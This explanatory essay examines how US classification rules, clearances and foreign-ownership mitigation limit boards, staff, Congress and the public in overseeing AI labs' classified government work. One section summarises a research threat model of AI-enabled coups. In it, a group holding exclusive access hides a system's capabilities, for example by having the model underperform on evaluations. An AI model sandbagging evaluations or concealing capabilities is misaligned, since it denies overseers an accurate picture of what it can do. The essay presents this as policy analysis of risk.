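# How national-security classification shields partnerships between AI labs and government from oversight

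## Classified partnerships between AI labs and government, and the checks on them

In a classified partnership, an AI lab and a government work together, and the government treats some or all of the work as a national-security secret. The lab may be selling a finished product or doing research with an intelligence agency. In either case, people who could ordinarily ask about the work, such as a company director or a member of a legislative committee, may have no legal right to an answer. The United States is the main case because most of the leading labs are there.

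### What labs and agencies do together

In much of the publicly known work, a company installs its model on a classified government network, and soldiers or analysts use it much as office workers use a commercial one. DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* names SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle as the firms that agreed in 2026 to deploy on the Defense Department's secret and top-secret networks.

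Labs also build systems for particular government users. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages of contract documents that the outlet sued to obtain. In July 2025 Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI each agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to "warfighting". A later amendment to OpenAI's agreement provides for company engineers to work inside military commands.

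Joint testing gives government specialists access to a model before its public release. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, encourages developers to grant 30 days of this access, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

The labs and the government also share findings with each other. Under the 2025 contracts, the department could give the labs test datasets and briefings on missions and threats. The labs agreed to forecast the risks of their coming models, and Google was to brief officials on adversaries' AI tactics in both classified and open settings. Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that by August 2026 the White House was working with AI firms on secret safety measures while lawmakers attacked its AI strategy as ad hoc. Sharing findings, unlike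 simply supplying a product, can create secrets within a lab. If an agency discovers a dangerous capability in a model and classifies the discovery, a few of the lab's employees may know something about the company's product that they cannot tell their colleagues.

The four 2025 contracts had ceilings of $200 million each. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes an official as saying that, after a contract dispute, the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified AI work from Anthropic to other vendors by September 2026. Intelligence agencies also use frontier models. *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that parts of the National Security Agency had Anthropic's Mythos 5 until they lost access in June. The Pentagon's figure of 1.3 million users refers to GenAI.mil, a platform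 for unclassified work.

### Levels, clearances and compartments

Presidents set almost all American secrecy rules. The basic text is *Executive Order 13526* (2009), and the Information Security Oversight Office, a unit of the National Archives, oversees its implementation. The most notable exception to presidential control, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*, is nuclear weapons information, which a 1954 statute governs.

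Classified information is information that a government official has formally marked as harmful to national security if disclosed, and that only authorised people may see. The official chooses among three levels according to the damage that disclosure could reasonably cause:

- Confidential: damage to national security.
- Secret: serious damage.
- Top Secret: exceptionally grave damage.

The government must also own or control the information, have produced it, or have had it produced on its behalf. A model that a company trained for the commercial market therefore does not become classified simply because it is dangerous. An agency's test results on that model, or a version that a lab tuned on secret data, can meet this condition much more easily.

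To see classified information, a person needs a security clearance, a signed nondisclosure agreement, and a "need to know". A clearance is an official finding that the person may be trusted with information up to a given level. Need to know means that the person's duties require the particular secret. People outside government tend to overlook this last requirement, though it greatly restricts who can see classified information. A lab's head of safety could hold a Top Secret clearance and still have no right to read about a classified project in the same building.

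Some classified information is held in compartments, which even people with the right clearance cannot see unless they are on a specific access list. A special access program is a classified program with stricter access and reporting rules than its classification level alone would require. Only a few senior officials may create one unless the president authorises someone else, and they must keep the number of people with access "reasonably small". For the most sensitive programs, an agency head may deny access to everyone at the Information Security Oversight Office except its director.

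Classification can hide the contents of a partnership or the fact that it exists. When only the contents are secret, outsiders can still ask about the parts they cannot read. For example, the government blacked out the entire "System Oversight" section of OpenAI's contract amendment of February 27, 2026 before The Intercept received the document, but a legislator can still demand that section by name. When a program's existence is classified, people who have never heard of it do not know to ask for its contract, and an agency may answer a records request by refusing to confirm or deny that it holds any records.

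Executive Order 13526 forbids officials to classify information to conceal lawbreaking, inefficiency or error, or to prevent embarrassment. It also encourages people with authorised access to challenge markings they think are improper. These safeguards are weak because only people who already have access can compare a marking with the contents.

### Who would normally look

If the same work were unclassified, a fairly long list of people could examine it and do something about what they found.

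| Who | What they can do | What they have to see first |
|---|---|---|
| **Company side** | | |
| Board of directors | Question or dismiss the chief executive, refuse a contract | The terms and the risks |
| Investors | Vote, sell, sue over misleading statements | Honest disclosures about the business |
| Safety staff | Test the model for its intended use, object to its release | The version supplied and how the customer uses it |
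| Other employees | Decline the work, protest, resign, report wrongdoing | That the project exists |
| Outside auditors | Compare the company's claims with the evidence | Model internals, training data, usage logs |
| **Public side** | | |
| Congress | Legislate, withhold money, summon witnesses | Programs, budgets and legal justifications |
| Courts | Halt unlawful conduct, award damages | A plaintiff who knows enough to sue, and evidence |
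| Press and the public | Publish, request agency records under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) | A source, or records that no exemption covers |
| Inspectors general | Audit and investigate an agency from inside, report to its head and to Congress | The agency's files and staff |

These checks depend on one another. Reporters often start with an uneasy employee, plaintiffs with a published story, and congressional committees with either. A rule that silences employees therefore also limits what reporters, plaintiffs and committees can learn, even if it never mentions them.

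Public checks also work poorly on secret matters, even when the overseers have clearances. In Just Security's *The Double Black Box*, the legal scholar Ashley Deeks describes a Congress short of staff and expertise and courts that largely defer to the executive. AI adds a second layer of opacity because an official may be unable to explain why a model recommended a target, and outsiders cannot see the official's reasoning either. Patel (2025), reviewing the book in which Deeks develops the idea, takes its central question to be how anyone can hold the executive accountable for AI used in secret.

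Deeks proposes some less traditional checks, including technology companies, because the government needs their expertise and infrastructure. The idea has some merit, since Anthropic refused a follow-up deal for classified networks in 2026 unless the contract prohibited domestic spying and autonomous weapons. But its main competitors quickly reached their own agreements, which suggests that one supplier has little leverage when others are available. Companies may also know less than people assume about how their tools are used. According to The Intercept, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was asked whether the company's tools had played a part in an airstrike that killed Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know. Classification may not be the whole reason, since software vendors often cannot see what their customers do.

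Companies are also interested parties. The Brennan Center for Justice's *The Business of Military AI* describes industry leaders increasingly helping to acquire, test and oversee technologies in which they have a financial stake. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, made a similar complaint to The Intercept about the labs' contractual risk forecasts, and would prefer independent assessments.

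### The argument from concentrated access

Weak oversight of military contractors is an old problem, but some researchers think AI makes it much more serious. The fullest statement of their case is *AI-Enabled Coups*, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, published by the research institute Forethought in April 2025.

They begin by noting that even dictators have until now depended on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom may refuse an order. AI systems able to do those people's jobs would remove that dependence. They mean systems that surpass top human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and hacking, and they judged that the models of April 2025 fell far short of that. The gap has since narrowed in hacking, at least. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' networks during tests.

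With such systems, the authors see three ways a small group's power could grow dangerously. Armies and ministries might deploy AI that openly obeys one leader. Someone might build AI that secretly obeys them. Or a few people might gain exclusive access to AI far stronger than anything their opponents have.

Government secrecy bears most directly on the part of the argument about exclusive access, which would come about roughly as follows. Rising costs reduce the number of leading AI projects, and a project whose AI can improve itself pulls ahead of the rest. A government might also merge projects for security. Within the leading project, managers restrict the most dangerous capabilities to fewer employees, while AI takes over research that once required many people to have access. A chief executive then demands unrestricted use, citing productivity or legal liability, or a head of state does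 so, citing national security. Finally, the group with access hides how capable its system is, perhaps by instructing the model to do badly on evaluations.

Secrecy makes it easier to restrict access to a model and to hide the restriction. An official can lawfully confine a model to a list of a dozen people by placing it in a classified compartment. Anyone off the list who asks why can lawfully be refused an answer, and anyone on the list who talks risks prosecution. None of this is evidence of bad intent, because a proper compartment looks the same from outside as an abusive one.

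The argument has weaknesses, and Davidson has conceded an important one. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast interview from August 2025, he thought it much less clear that a head of state could stage a coup through exclusive access alone. The most obvious use of such access would be to get advice on placing loyal AI systems in the armed forces. He also described a path that needs hardly any secrecy, in which a president, amid tension with China, openly insists that military robots obey the commander-in-chief and prevails over the objections. Better access for overseers would do little to prevent this, because everyone would already know about it.

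The evidence is also indirect. Forethought relies on invented scenarios and on the history of coups, including more than 200 that succeeded between 1950 and 2010. Davidson calls coups very rare in robust democracies, and it is hard to see how that record could yield a probability for an AI-enabled coup. For readers who find the scenario far-fetched, Deeks gives a more ordinary reason for oversight, which is that officials who work in secret, even honest and competent ones, are prone to sloppiness and groupthink.

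### What secrecy protects

Labs and agencies have good reason to keep some things secret. A trained model consists largely of numbers called weights, and anyone who steals them can run the model without paying for the research and can try to remove its safeguards. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have recruited from US intelligence to counter spying by foreign states. It quotes the chief executive of the firm Strider, who says big technology companies are targets "in the same way" as countries. *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that a June 2026 memorandum from President Trump directed agencies to protect frontier models and their data centers from foreign adversaries and to deepen partnerships with AI companies.

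Model weights are easier to keep secret without weakening oversight, because a board or a congressional committee can do its job without a copy of them. It needs to know what the model can do, who is using it and for what. Information about capabilities is harder to share safely, because a report that a model can break into a certain kind of system may help an attacker even without the details.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar accept much of this. They would not share military capabilities widely, and they would give strong hacking capabilities first to people who defend critical systems. Where publication would be dangerous, they want developers to inform several trusted groups instead:

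- a significant number of the developer's own employees
- officials in the executive branch
- legislators from all major parties
- expert bodies, including independent auditors with enough access to check that any redactions are appropriate

They argue that the worst arrangement is for a single actor to have sole access, but that full publication risks handing the capability to terrorists or hostile states. Informing several independent groups is meant to avoid both. This seems right but incomplete, because they do not measure how quickly the risk of a leak grows as more groups are informed. A counterintelligence officer might well estimate that risk to be higher than they do.

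The disagreement is sharpest over employees. In *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem*, DiMolfetta and Croxton (2026) report that, after an alleged attempt to make recordings at OpenAI, researchers argued that AI companies need tighter controls on what staff can access. Yet ordinary staff are well placed to notice an executive misusing a model, and Forethought treats senior insiders as the most serious threat to a lab's security. Controls that restrict engineers' access but not the chief executive's would make theft harder, but they would also make it easier for senior leaders to misuse models.

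## How information becomes classified, and why too much does

Executive Order 13526 has governed most American classification since 2010, and the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) oversees it. National Security Council staff set out to overhaul the rules in 2022, but their work led to no new policies, according to ISOO's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025). The order was still in force in August 2026, when ISOO (2026) issued appeal procedures under it.

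### From a decision to a marked document

Only an official with "original classification authority" can classify information for the first time. The president, the vice president and agency heads have this authority and can delegate it in writing. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) received reports of 1,661 delegations from 19 agencies in fiscal year 2024.

The order sets three conditions besides that authority. The government must own, control, or have produced or commissioned the information. The information must belong to one of eight subject categories. And the official must be able to identify or describe some damage to national security that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause. AI research could fit at least two of the categories: scientific or technological matters relating to national security, and the capabilities or vulnerabilities of systems. The official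 does not have to put the damage in writing, and the marking needs only a concise reason that cites a category.

Officials are not supposed to classify information if they have significant doubt about the need to, but the clause that says so gives no one a right to enforce it in court.

Most marking happens later, through derivative classification. Anyone who summarises or paraphrases classified material, or who follows a classification guide, carries the original marking forward without needing original classification authority. A guide lists which facts about a subject are secret, at what level and for how long. A cleared engineer at an AI lab who writes a memo on a classified project would mark it according to decisions an official made, perhaps years earlier. If the engineer draws on several sources, the memo stays classified for the longest period that applies to any of them.

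The official who first classifies information must set a date or event at which the secrecy ends. If the official can't determine an earlier date, the default is ten years, though the official can choose up to 25. The order automatically declassifies records of permanent historical value at 25 years unless an exemption applies. A test report on an AI model classified in 2026 with the default marking would stay secret until 2036, when probably nobody will be using the model.

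People who disagree with a marking can contest it in two ways. Someone with authorised access can challenge it inside the agency, which must protect them from retribution. An outsider can request a declassification review, but the order requires the request to describe the document well enough for the agency to find it, which is hard when the document's existence is secret.

Appeals on both routes go to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel. Its six members are senior officials, one each from the National Archives, the National Security Advisor's staff, the Director of National Intelligence's office, and the State, Justice and Defense departments. Most of them work for agencies that classify information. An agency head who loses can appeal to the president, and the information stays classified in the meantime.

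### The government's reach over a lab's own research

Suppose a lab uses its own money and staff to discover a cheap way to train models that break into computers. The government neither owns nor produced the discovery, and the lab did not produce it for the government. The order therefore does not cover the discovery unless the government somehow controls it.

A discovery about a lab's model falls within the classification system if the lab produced it for the government, for example under a Pentagon research contract. It also does if the government produced it, for example when a National Security Agency team made the discovery while testing the model. The government can also classify the capability threshold it sets under Executive Order 14409, even if it owns none of the models being measured.

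"Control" is the least clear part of the test because the order does not define it. When a lab lends an agency a copy of a model's weights, the agency plainly controls that copy, but it is much less certain that the agency controls the information in the copy the lab kept. A government lawyer could argue that it does if the loan agreement lets the agency restrict release, and the lab's lawyer could reply that a loan does not transfer ownership. A lab that hopes for more contracts has little reason to take the question to court.

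Labs can also start the process. A contractor or grantee who produces something that seems to need classification must protect it and send it to the relevant agency, which has 30 days to decide.

The Atomic Energy Act, by contrast, makes a broad class of information about nuclear weapons and nuclear material secret from the moment it is created, regardless of who creates it or who pays for the work. No official has to decide to classify it. Lawyers call such information "born secret".

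Patent law falls somewhere between the two systems. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, an agency can tell the patent office that publishing an application would harm national security. The office then withholds the patent and orders the inventor to keep the invention secret for up to a year at a time, with no limit on renewals. The order can apply even if the government has no stake in the invention, though the inventor can seek compensation. The Act reaches private research in a way that Executive Order 13526 does not, but mainly when someone applies for a patent. If a lab keeps its training methods as trade secrets, the patent office has no application to review.

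Mark and Scher (2025) conclude in *Governing AI R&D* that the government could not extend the nuclear approach to AI under existing law. Courts now expect Congress to authorise clearly any agency action of major economic or political significance, a rule the Supreme Court applied to power-plant emissions in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). No statute clearly authorises an agency to classify private AI research. The Defense Production Act, which President Biden used for AI reporting rules, exists to secure supplies for national defence, and Mark and Scher doubt that it would allow restrictions on publication. They consider research classification sound policy, which makes their conclusion that nobody currently has the power to impose it more persuasive.

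A new statute would still face the First Amendment. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect AI research as speech, with stronger protection for academic work than for commercial work. Stopping someone from publishing it would then be a prior restraint, which courts presume to be unconstitutional. Classification alone did not stop the *New York Times* from printing the Pentagon Papers in 1971, so the government had to ask a court to do so. The government lost after failing to show that publication would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage, and the newspaper went on printing the documents.

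The government won once, in 1979, when a federal judge stopped *The Progressive* magazine from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. A newspaper then published similar material, the government dropped the case, and no higher court ruled on it. Mark and Scher think the government would find it harder to win a case about AI, because in September 2025 nobody had shown that AI could cause comparable destruction. The break-ins by AI models in 2026 give government lawyers better evidence, but they fall far short of irreparable damage to the country. Model weights may be easier to restrict than papers. Mark and Scher argue that weights instruct a machine rather than communicate ideas between people, so the First Amendment probably does not protect them.

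For now, the government can classify a lab's research mostly when the lab has entered an agreement such as a contract, a grant or a testing arrangement. The lab's lawyers can at least read the terms before it signs.

### Why officials mark too much

Overclassification means classifying information that does not need protection, or classifying information at too high a level or for too long. On paper, the penalties are the same as for leaking. Under the order, officials and contractors who knowingly, wilfully or negligently do either can face a reprimand, suspension or loss of access.

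In practice, an analyst who is unsure whether a paragraph about a model's weaknesses is secret risks more by leaving it unmarked than by marking it. If she wrongly leaves it unmarked, she may lose her clearance and with it her career, and in a serious case she could be prosecuted under the Espionage Act. Mark and Scher cite a count of at least a dozen leak prosecutions under President Obama's attorney general. If she wrongly marks it Secret, probably nothing happens to her. The harm falls on people who will never read the paragraph and so cannot complain about it.

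Her managers face much the same choice, and derivative classification multiplies its effects. Because of one cautious line in a guide, writers can mark thousands of documents as classified without ever considering whether disclosure would do any harm. ISOO examined nine guides in fiscal year 2024 and found problems in eight. Three either gave no specific reasons for classification or left too much of the decision to the reader.

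Congress tried to reduce overclassification in 2010 by passing the Reducing Over-Classification Act, as the Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526* notes. But a provision in a current bill would add a step to disclosure without adding one to classification. The bill, described in the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), would require intelligence agencies to notify Congress when they release properly classified information because the public interest outweighs the need for secrecy. There may be a good reason for this requirement, since officials can declassify selectively for political advantage.

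### How much is too much

Nobody has a reliable figure for how much information is classified unnecessarily. The best-known inquiry is the Commission on Protecting and Reducing Government Secrecy, chaired by Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan. Its 1997 report found excessive secrecy across the government and recommended that Congress establish the classification system by statute, which Congress has not done. The commission had to rely on other people's estimates of the amount of unnecessary classification, including one from Rodney McDaniel, a senior National Security Council official under President Reagan, who thought that only about 10% of classification protected legitimate secrets.

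Later officials gave lower estimates of overclassification, though still high ones. In 2004 Carol Haave, a Pentagon official responsible for security, told a House subcommittee that perhaps half of classified information was overclassified. Thomas Kean, who chaired the 9/11 Commission, said that three-quarters of the classified material he read should not have been classified. They knew the system well, so their estimates deserve some weight. But the estimates were based on impressions rather than a sample of documents, and Kean had read an unusual selection.

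ISOO's annual counts look more scientific. The 2004 figures below come from ISOO's *Report to the President 2004*, and those for later years from summaries of its reports by Price (2015, *NARA's Information Security Oversight Office Releases Annual Report to the President (FY2014)*), the National Coalition for History, and Price (2017, *National Archives*).

| Fiscal year | Original decisions | Derivative decisions | Source |
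|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 351,150 | 15.3 million | ISOO |
| 2014 | 46,800 | 77.5 million | Price |
| 2015 | 53,425 | 52.8 million | National Coalition for History |
| 2016 | 39,240 | 55.2 million | Price |

The number of officials who could make original classification decisions also fell, from 4,007 in 2004 to 2,362 in 2011. The 2011 figure was the lowest on record at the time, according to infoDOCKET's *NARA's Information Security Oversight Office Releases 32nd Annual Report to the President* (2012). By 2016 there were about 1,400 derivative decisions for every original one, so reforms that focus on the few people with original authority do not affect most classification decisions.

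The counts measure how much agencies classify but not how much of it they classify wrongly, and agencies report the numbers themselves. Reported derivative decisions fell by a third from 2014 to 2015. A real drop that large is hard to believe, and a change in counting seems at least as likely. By fiscal year 2018, ISOO was overhauling its data collection. Its inspectors later visited an agency that had reported hundreds of classified documents and found that most were email replies or forwards.

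In its fiscal year 2024 inspections, ISOO reviewed 161 documents at five agencies and found errors or discrepancies in 34%. The most common fault was a missing list of sources, so the 34% is not an overclassification rate. Five agencies is also a small sample, and four of them mainly used information that other agencies had classified.

The appeals panel offers the most direct test, because its members read the disputed material and decide whether it should stay secret. In the same year it ruled on 33 documents from 14 declassification appeals. It released 20 in full and six in part, and upheld the agency on seven. For 79% of the documents, then, an agency had withheld material that the panel thought it could release. But these documents are not typical, because people appeal only when they expect to find something worth having. The panel also had about 1,200 appeals pending. It decided or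 closed 58 that year and received 34 new ones, and at that rate it would need about 50 years to clear the backlog.

A defender of the system can reply that most of this material was properly classified at the time. The documents the panel released included papers on Laos from 1961 and intelligence on Iraq from the 1991 Gulf War. Troop positions and sources that needed protection then may be harmless to reveal now, so a reversal decades later does not show that the original classifier made a mistake. The panel also upheld the National Security Agency's decision in the only challenge from inside the government that it ruled on in 2024, though it told the agency to mark more precisely which portions were secret.

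This reply is a good answer to anyone who uses the panel's record to accuse officials of misjudging material when they marked it. It does not address Haave's or Kean's estimates, which concerned fairly recent material. Nor does it excuse late declassification, since the order requires agencies to declassify information as soon as it no longer meets the standard. According to the Public Interest Declassification Board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026), the government was still withholding 17 interview transcripts and a summary of presidential intelligence briefings from the 9/11 Commission's records, against the commission's stated wishes. The board exists to promote public access, so it is not neutral, but the delay is undisputed. Information that is properly classified for one year but stays secret for ten hinders oversight of a running AI project nearly as much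 as information that should never have been classified.

### Classifying to conceal

Section 1.7 of the order forbids officials to classify information "in order to" hide lawbreaking, prevent embarrassment or restrain competition, so the ban depends on the official's motive. Suppose a lab's model fails a safety test on a military network. Disclosing the result would embarrass the lab and the Pentagon, and it could also help an adversary attack the network. An official who classifies the result can truthfully cite the risk of attack, however much the wish to avoid embarrassment influenced the decision.

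Enforcement is mostly internal. If ISOO's director finds a violation, the director reports it to the agency, whose head decides on any punishment. ISOO says it can also require the agency to declassify the information. Members of the public cannot sue under the order. ISOO's inspectors check documents for overclassification and faulty markings, but a document seldom shows why someone wanted it kept secret. In 2024, the inspectors found that one agency's training for derivative classifiers did not cover everything in section 1.7.

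Records occasionally prove why officials classified something. In an April 1947 memo, Colonel O. G. Haywood, writing for the Atomic Energy Commission, told officials at Oak Ridge not to release documents on human experiments that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits", and to mark them Secret. The motive is much less clear in the most famous suspected case, *United States v. Reynolds*, where people still argue about why the Air Force withheld an accident report.

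Between 1945 and 1947, government-backed doctors injected plutonium into 18 hospital patients to learn how the body absorbs and excretes it. The reporter Eileen Welsome identified several of the patients in 1993, and President Clinton then appointed an advisory committee. In 1995 the committee reported that the doctors had probably told no more than one of the 18 patients that the injections were part of an experiment that would not benefit them. It also concluded that officials had kept information secret because they feared embarrassment and legal liability. The government settled with patients' families in 1996, almost half a century after the experiments ended.

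The case is old and predates the present ban, so it is weak evidence of how often officials conceal wrongdoing today. It does show how hard concealment is to prove. Proof was possible here only because Haywood wrote his reasons down, the memo survived, and a president ordered agencies to open their files. An official who knows about section 1.7 would probably not write that memo now.

### The Pentagon's plan to classify with AI

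The Pentagon accepts that its classification system works badly. *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg, in an October 2026 memo, blamed outdated procedures for incorrect classifications and for keeping data where other parts of the department cannot use it. An earlier notice to industry described frequent overclassification and a backlog of roughly 140 million paper pages.

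Feinberg ordered a small trial, within six months, of the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME), a set of AI tools that the Air Force developed. If the trial succeeds, ACME is to become "the single, digital authoritative reference" for all the Defense Department's original classification decisions. By late November the department was rolling the system out, according to Federal News Network's *DoD rolls out new system to improve classified information handling* (2026).

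A shared reference could make two offices less likely to mark the same fact differently, and staff could stop relying on outdated guides. AI has already helped with declassification. ISOO reports that the State Department had put 450,000 diplomatic cables through an AI-assisted review by June 2024.

The system could spread mistakes faster. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security told Lawrence that it might wrongly clear sensitive information for sharing without anyone noticing. He also worried that an adversary could piece together a secret from many harmless releases. It is just as possible that such tools would classify too much. If developers train or test the tools on past markings, the tools may reproduce decades of overcaution. A manager who fears leaks more than delays can also set them to classify anything doubtful.

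It is also unclear who would make the decisions. The order defines an original classification authority as an individual with written authorisation, so a person apparently still has to decide, even if software drafts the marking. But an official who approves hundreds of drafts a day may exercise little judgment over each one. The Pentagon did not immediately say which AI models the pilot would use. If they come from an existing supplier, a lab's product could help determine which facts about that lab's government work stay secret.

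## Facility clearances and what a company's board and staff may know

Before a lab can hold classified information, the government must clear both the company and the people who will handle the information. The rules, in Part 117 of Title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations, are meant to prevent leaks, but they may also keep most of a company's directors from finding out what the company is doing for the government.

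### Getting a facility clearance

A facility clearance is the government's finding that a company, as distinct from a person, may hold classified contracts. A company cannot apply for one itself. According to *§ 117.9 Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, a government customer or an already cleared contractor must sponsor the company for work that requires access. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), part of the Pentagon, then decides for most contractors. The company must be organised under American law, be located in the United States and have a record of lawful conduct. It may not advertise its clearance, but it may advertise jobs that require one, so outsiders can sometimes guess from its vacancies that it is cleared.

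The senior manager accountable for the facility, the security officer and the person who runs the insider-threat programme must each hold a personal clearance at the same level as the company's. One employee can hold more than one of these posts. The eCFR's *§ 117.7 Procedures* requires the senior manager to "remain fully informed of the facility's classified operations". At a lab, the senior manager would probably be the chief executive or the head of a government subsidiary.

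Other people with power over the company, such as directors and majority owners, also count as key management. DCSA can insist on clearing them or let the company exclude them from classified information. To exclude a director, the board passes a resolution affirming that the director "will not require, will not have, and can be effectively and formally excluded from" that information. The board also affirms that the director's position gives them no way to harm the company's performance of classified contracts. It can limit the exclusion to Top Secret material so that the director can still see Secret material.

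The basic rule doesn't require any director from outside management to be cleared. DCSA can ask for more, but a wholly American-owned lab could lawfully keep all its independent directors out of its classified work.

### When the company has foreign investors

Stricter requirements apply to a company under foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI). Under § 117.11 in the eCFR, a company is under FOCI if a foreign interest has power over its management that could expose classified information or harm work on a classified contract. Such power can come from debts and customers as well as shares. Verstein (2018), in *The Corporate Governance of National Security*, reports that companies had to declare when foreigners together supplied more than 30% of their revenue or income. A lab with paying users around the world could easily exceed that threshold without any foreign shareholders.

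A company may be able to solve a problem other than ownership by ending a loan or physically separating the unit that does classified work. If the problem is ownership, the remedy depends on how much power the shares give their owner. The table lists the instruments, mildest first, and draws on the federal rule and the guidance in DCSA's *Mitigation Agreements*.

| Instrument | Foreign investor's power | Who sits on the board | Which directors may see classified work | What the foreign investor still decides |
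|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board resolution | Cannot elect a director | The existing directors | Any who hold clearances | Votes its shares as before |
| Security control agreement | Can name a director but does not control the company | The investor's director, at least one cleared outside director, and others | Cleared outside directors and cleared officers | Votes its shares and has a voice in business decisions |
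| Special security agreement | Effectively controls the company | Typically three cleared outside directors, one or two cleared officers, and one or two uncleared directors for the investor | Outside directors and cleared officers; the most sensitive material may need a separate national-interest finding | Keeps its ownership rights and a voice in the business, but not a board majority |
| Proxy agreement | Effectively controls the company | Three cleared proxy holders and the directors they elect | Proxy holders and cleared officers, at any level | Approves major asset sales, mortgages, mergers, dissolution and bankruptcy |
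| Voting trust | Effectively controls the company | Three cleared trustees and the directors they elect | Trustees and cleared officers, at any level | The same few matters, but the trustees hold legal title to its shares |

In DCSA's examples, a company needs only a board resolution if a British investor holds 10% of the votes and has no right to a board seat. The board names the shareholder, certifies that it can keep the shareholder away from classified information, and repeats the certification every year. If a Danish firm holds 25% and has a right to a seat, the company needs a security control agreement.

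An outside director in this system is a US citizen who lives in the country and has no previous tie to the company or the investor. Foreign investors propose the candidates, but DCSA must approve them. Investors' representatives, known as inside directors, may not see classified information even when they need it to understand the company's risks. Verstein notes that an investor cannot avoid this restriction by nominating a trusted statesman who already has a clearance.

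These boards are fairly common among defence contractors. Verstein counted almost 400 companies using the three stronger kinds of arrangement in 2015. Directors who represented the government held a majority on nearly 90% of those companies' boards and every seat on 19%.

Foreign investors dislike the strictest arrangements. In 1992 Thomson-CSF, which the French state controlled, agreed to pay $450 million for the missile division of the bankrupt LTV Corporation. Thomson would have accepted a special security agreement, but US officials wanted a proxy agreement, which would have denied it a say in budgets or the chief executive's pay. Thomson withdrew, and the next bidders offered $385 million. An AI lab raising money abroad has a similar reason to keep foreign stakes small.

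The separation can also protect the owner from liability. In a 2013 case that Verstein describes, a foreign parent escaped liability for harm its American contractor had allegedly done, although the parent owned all of the contractor and had two of its own directors on the contractor's board. The court took the agreement with the Pentagon as proof that the parent had too little influence to be responsible.

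All the arrangements except a board resolution require a government security committee, a permanent committee of the board. Its members are the outside directors, proxy holders or trustees, along with directors who are cleared company officers. They make sure the company protects classified information and that someone investigates violations. The company's security officer advises the committee and works under its authority. Management cannot replace that officer without the committee chair's agreement.

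So far, companies have had to meet FOCI requirements mainly for classified contracts. The Defense Department's *Mitigating Risks Related to Foreign Ownership, Control, or Influence* (2026), published in the Federal Register in May 2026, proposes applying them to unclassified contracts as well. According to the law firm Venable's *Foreign-Owned Defense Firms Take Note* (2026), a senior official could extend the requirements even to commercial-type contracts that might endanger national security. Under such a rule, a lab that sold the Pentagon an ordinary chatbot might have to disclose its foreign investors and restrict their influence.

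### One contract at an invented lab

A hypothetical Delaware lab has nine directors. The chief executive, the chief technology officer and a retired admiral have clearances. The other six are a Canadian co-founder, a venture capitalist, three independent directors and a representative of a foreign sovereign wealth fund. The fund owns 15% of the voting shares and may name one director. About 40% of the lab's researchers are not US citizens. An intelligence agency offers $150 million for a version of the lab's model trained on intercepted messages.

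The fund has a board seat but does not control the company, so DCSA would probably accept a security control agreement with the admiral as outside director. The board would pass a resolution excluding the six uncleared directors from access to classified information. The government security committee would consist of the admiral and the two executives, so two of its three members would oversee work they also run.

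The chief executive, as the accountable senior manager, and the security officer would learn about the contract first. The chief technology officer would learn what his duties required. The admiral would learn enough to check that the lab was protecting the information. He could read about the model's purpose only if he had a need to know, and if the agency put the work in a compartment, it could leave him off the access list.

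What the six excluded directors learn depends on which facts are classified. If the contract's existence is unclassified, they might know the price, the customer and the number of engineers involved. If even its existence is classified, they might see only a larger figure for government revenue. The fund's representative could not learn more than the others, and the fund would presumably learn less.

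Part 117 does not take away an excluded director's vote. Under Delaware's default rules, a majority of the directors at a properly attended meeting can act for the board, so the lab could approve the contract in several ways:

- The full board could vote on an unclassified summary. The six uninformed directors would have the majority.
- The board could delegate classified contracts to a committee of the three cleared directors. The two executives could outvote the admiral.
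- The chief executive could sign alone, if the board had already given management authority over contracts of that size.

A lab that did a lot of classified work would probably choose a committee, because few directors want to approve a $150 million contract they can't read. The six excluded directors would still have some crude powers, such as refusing all intelligence work, capping its share of revenue or dismissing the chief executive. They may not be able to order the lab to abandon a contract it was already performing, because the board has affirmed that they are in no position to harm such work. If they tried, DCSA might reconsider their exclusion, or even the lab's clearance.

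There is good reason to deny access to the sovereign wealth fund's director, who might pass secrets to a foreign government, willingly or under pressure. The agency has no obvious way to rule that out. That reasoning is much weaker for the three independent directors, who lack access because nobody has required them to have it. Some of them might pass a background check without trouble.

### What happens to the safety team

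Employees face tighter limits than directors. The eCFR requires contractors to request clearances for as few employees as the work allows, and forbids them to build a "cache" of cleared staff. A lab therefore cannot get clearances for its safety researchers just because it might need them later, and has to show that a contract requires their access.

Non-citizens can get only a limited authorisation, and only in rare cases where the government urgently needs their skills and no suitable citizen is readily available. This authorisation does not cover Top Secret or intelligence information, so none of the invented lab's foreign researchers could work on the intercepted messages. If its safety team had 30 members and the same mix of nationalities as the research staff, 12 would be ineligible. The contract might require access for only two or three of the other 18, or for none.

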